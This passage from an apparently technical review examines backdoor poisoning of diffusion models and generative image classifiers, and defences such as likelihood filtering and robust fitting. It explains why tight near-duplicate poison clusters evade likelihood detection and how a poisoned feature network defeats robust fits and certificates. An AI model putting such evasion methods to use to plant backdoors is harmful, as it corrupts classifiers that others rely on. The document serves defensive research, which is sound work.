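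Some poison designed for discriminative networks may not work on diffusion models. Pan and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack, which adds noise calculated to confuse an image classifier. The diffusion model learned to reproduce the trigger, but it generated no images of the wrong class. An attacker who designed the noise for a diffusion model might do better.

A defender can also inspect a generative model by generating examples of each class. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent on ImageNette, a set of ten classes of photograph, 73 per cent of the images generated for the target class contained the trigger, compared with a calculated share of about 47 per cent among the training images with that label. Standard detectors of poisoned images therefore worked better on the generated images than on the training set. Generated images can also spread an attack. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025)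 describes a poisoned diffusion model whose images look correct but carry hidden triggers into classifiers trained on them.

### Likelihood as a poison detector

A generative model assigns every input a likelihood, so discarding the least likely training examples seems a natural way to remove poison. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma use a similar rule to detect altered inputs, rejecting a new input if its log-likelihood is too many standard deviations below the training average. They tested the rule only on models trained on clean data.

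A flexible model trained on poisoned data may assign a fairly high likelihood to the poison. Suppose 5 per cent of a class forms a tight cluster at 40, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the genuine examples are centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned both groups gives the centre of the poisoned cluster the same likelihood as a genuine example only 1.1 standard deviations from the genuine mean. Removing the least likely 5 per cent of the class would then remove only about a tenth of the poison, and the other examples removed would be genuine. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would place the cluster more than four standard deviations from its mean, so the same rule would remove all the poison, but the Gaussian would distort the classifier's boundary. Near-identical copies are therefore the hardest poison to detect from a flexible model's likelihood,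 and they are also easy to make.

Scoring each random half of the data with a model fitted to the other half doesn't solve this, because both halves contain the cluster. The defender needs a model fitted to trusted data, or a comparison between classes, as in the BIC mixture defence. Even a clean model is an imperfect detector. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma note that existing generative models fail to detect some outliers. They suggest also rejecting inputs whose likelihood is suspiciously high, but leave this for later work.

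### Features from a poisoned network

Many generative classifiers for images work on features from a pretrained network. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma raised the accuracy of their VAE classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 to about 90 per cent by using features from VGG16, a discriminative network. The Robust Generative classifier also uses features from a discriminative network and fits LDA to them.

If an attacker has poisoned the feature network, a robust fit on top of it may achieve nothing. Suppose the network gives a dog with a square the same features as a typical deer. The median or the MCD can then find the centre of the genuine deer features exactly, but the dog with the square will lie at that centre, and its likelihood will be too high for a likelihood test to reject it. A certificate calculated for the final classifier doesn't cover poison that changed the feature network either, because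 it is valid only for fixed features. To avoid this problem, a voting scheme has to train a separate feature network on each part of the data, or take one from a source the attacker could not reach.

Earlier layers may retain more of the original image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found that generative classifiers were significantly more robust to altered inputs when they used features from a middle layer of VGG16 rather than a later one. Their experiment used a clean network, so it does not show whether this also helps when the network is poisoned. Training the feature network without labels protects it from label flipping, but an attacker who can alter images could still influence the network.

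Any trained component placed in front of a classifier has the same problem. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) studies diffusion models that clean up images before classification to stop evasion. When 1 per cent of the data used to fine-tune such a model contained the attacker's trigger, the trigger caused errors in 75 per cent of attempts, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 89 per cent.
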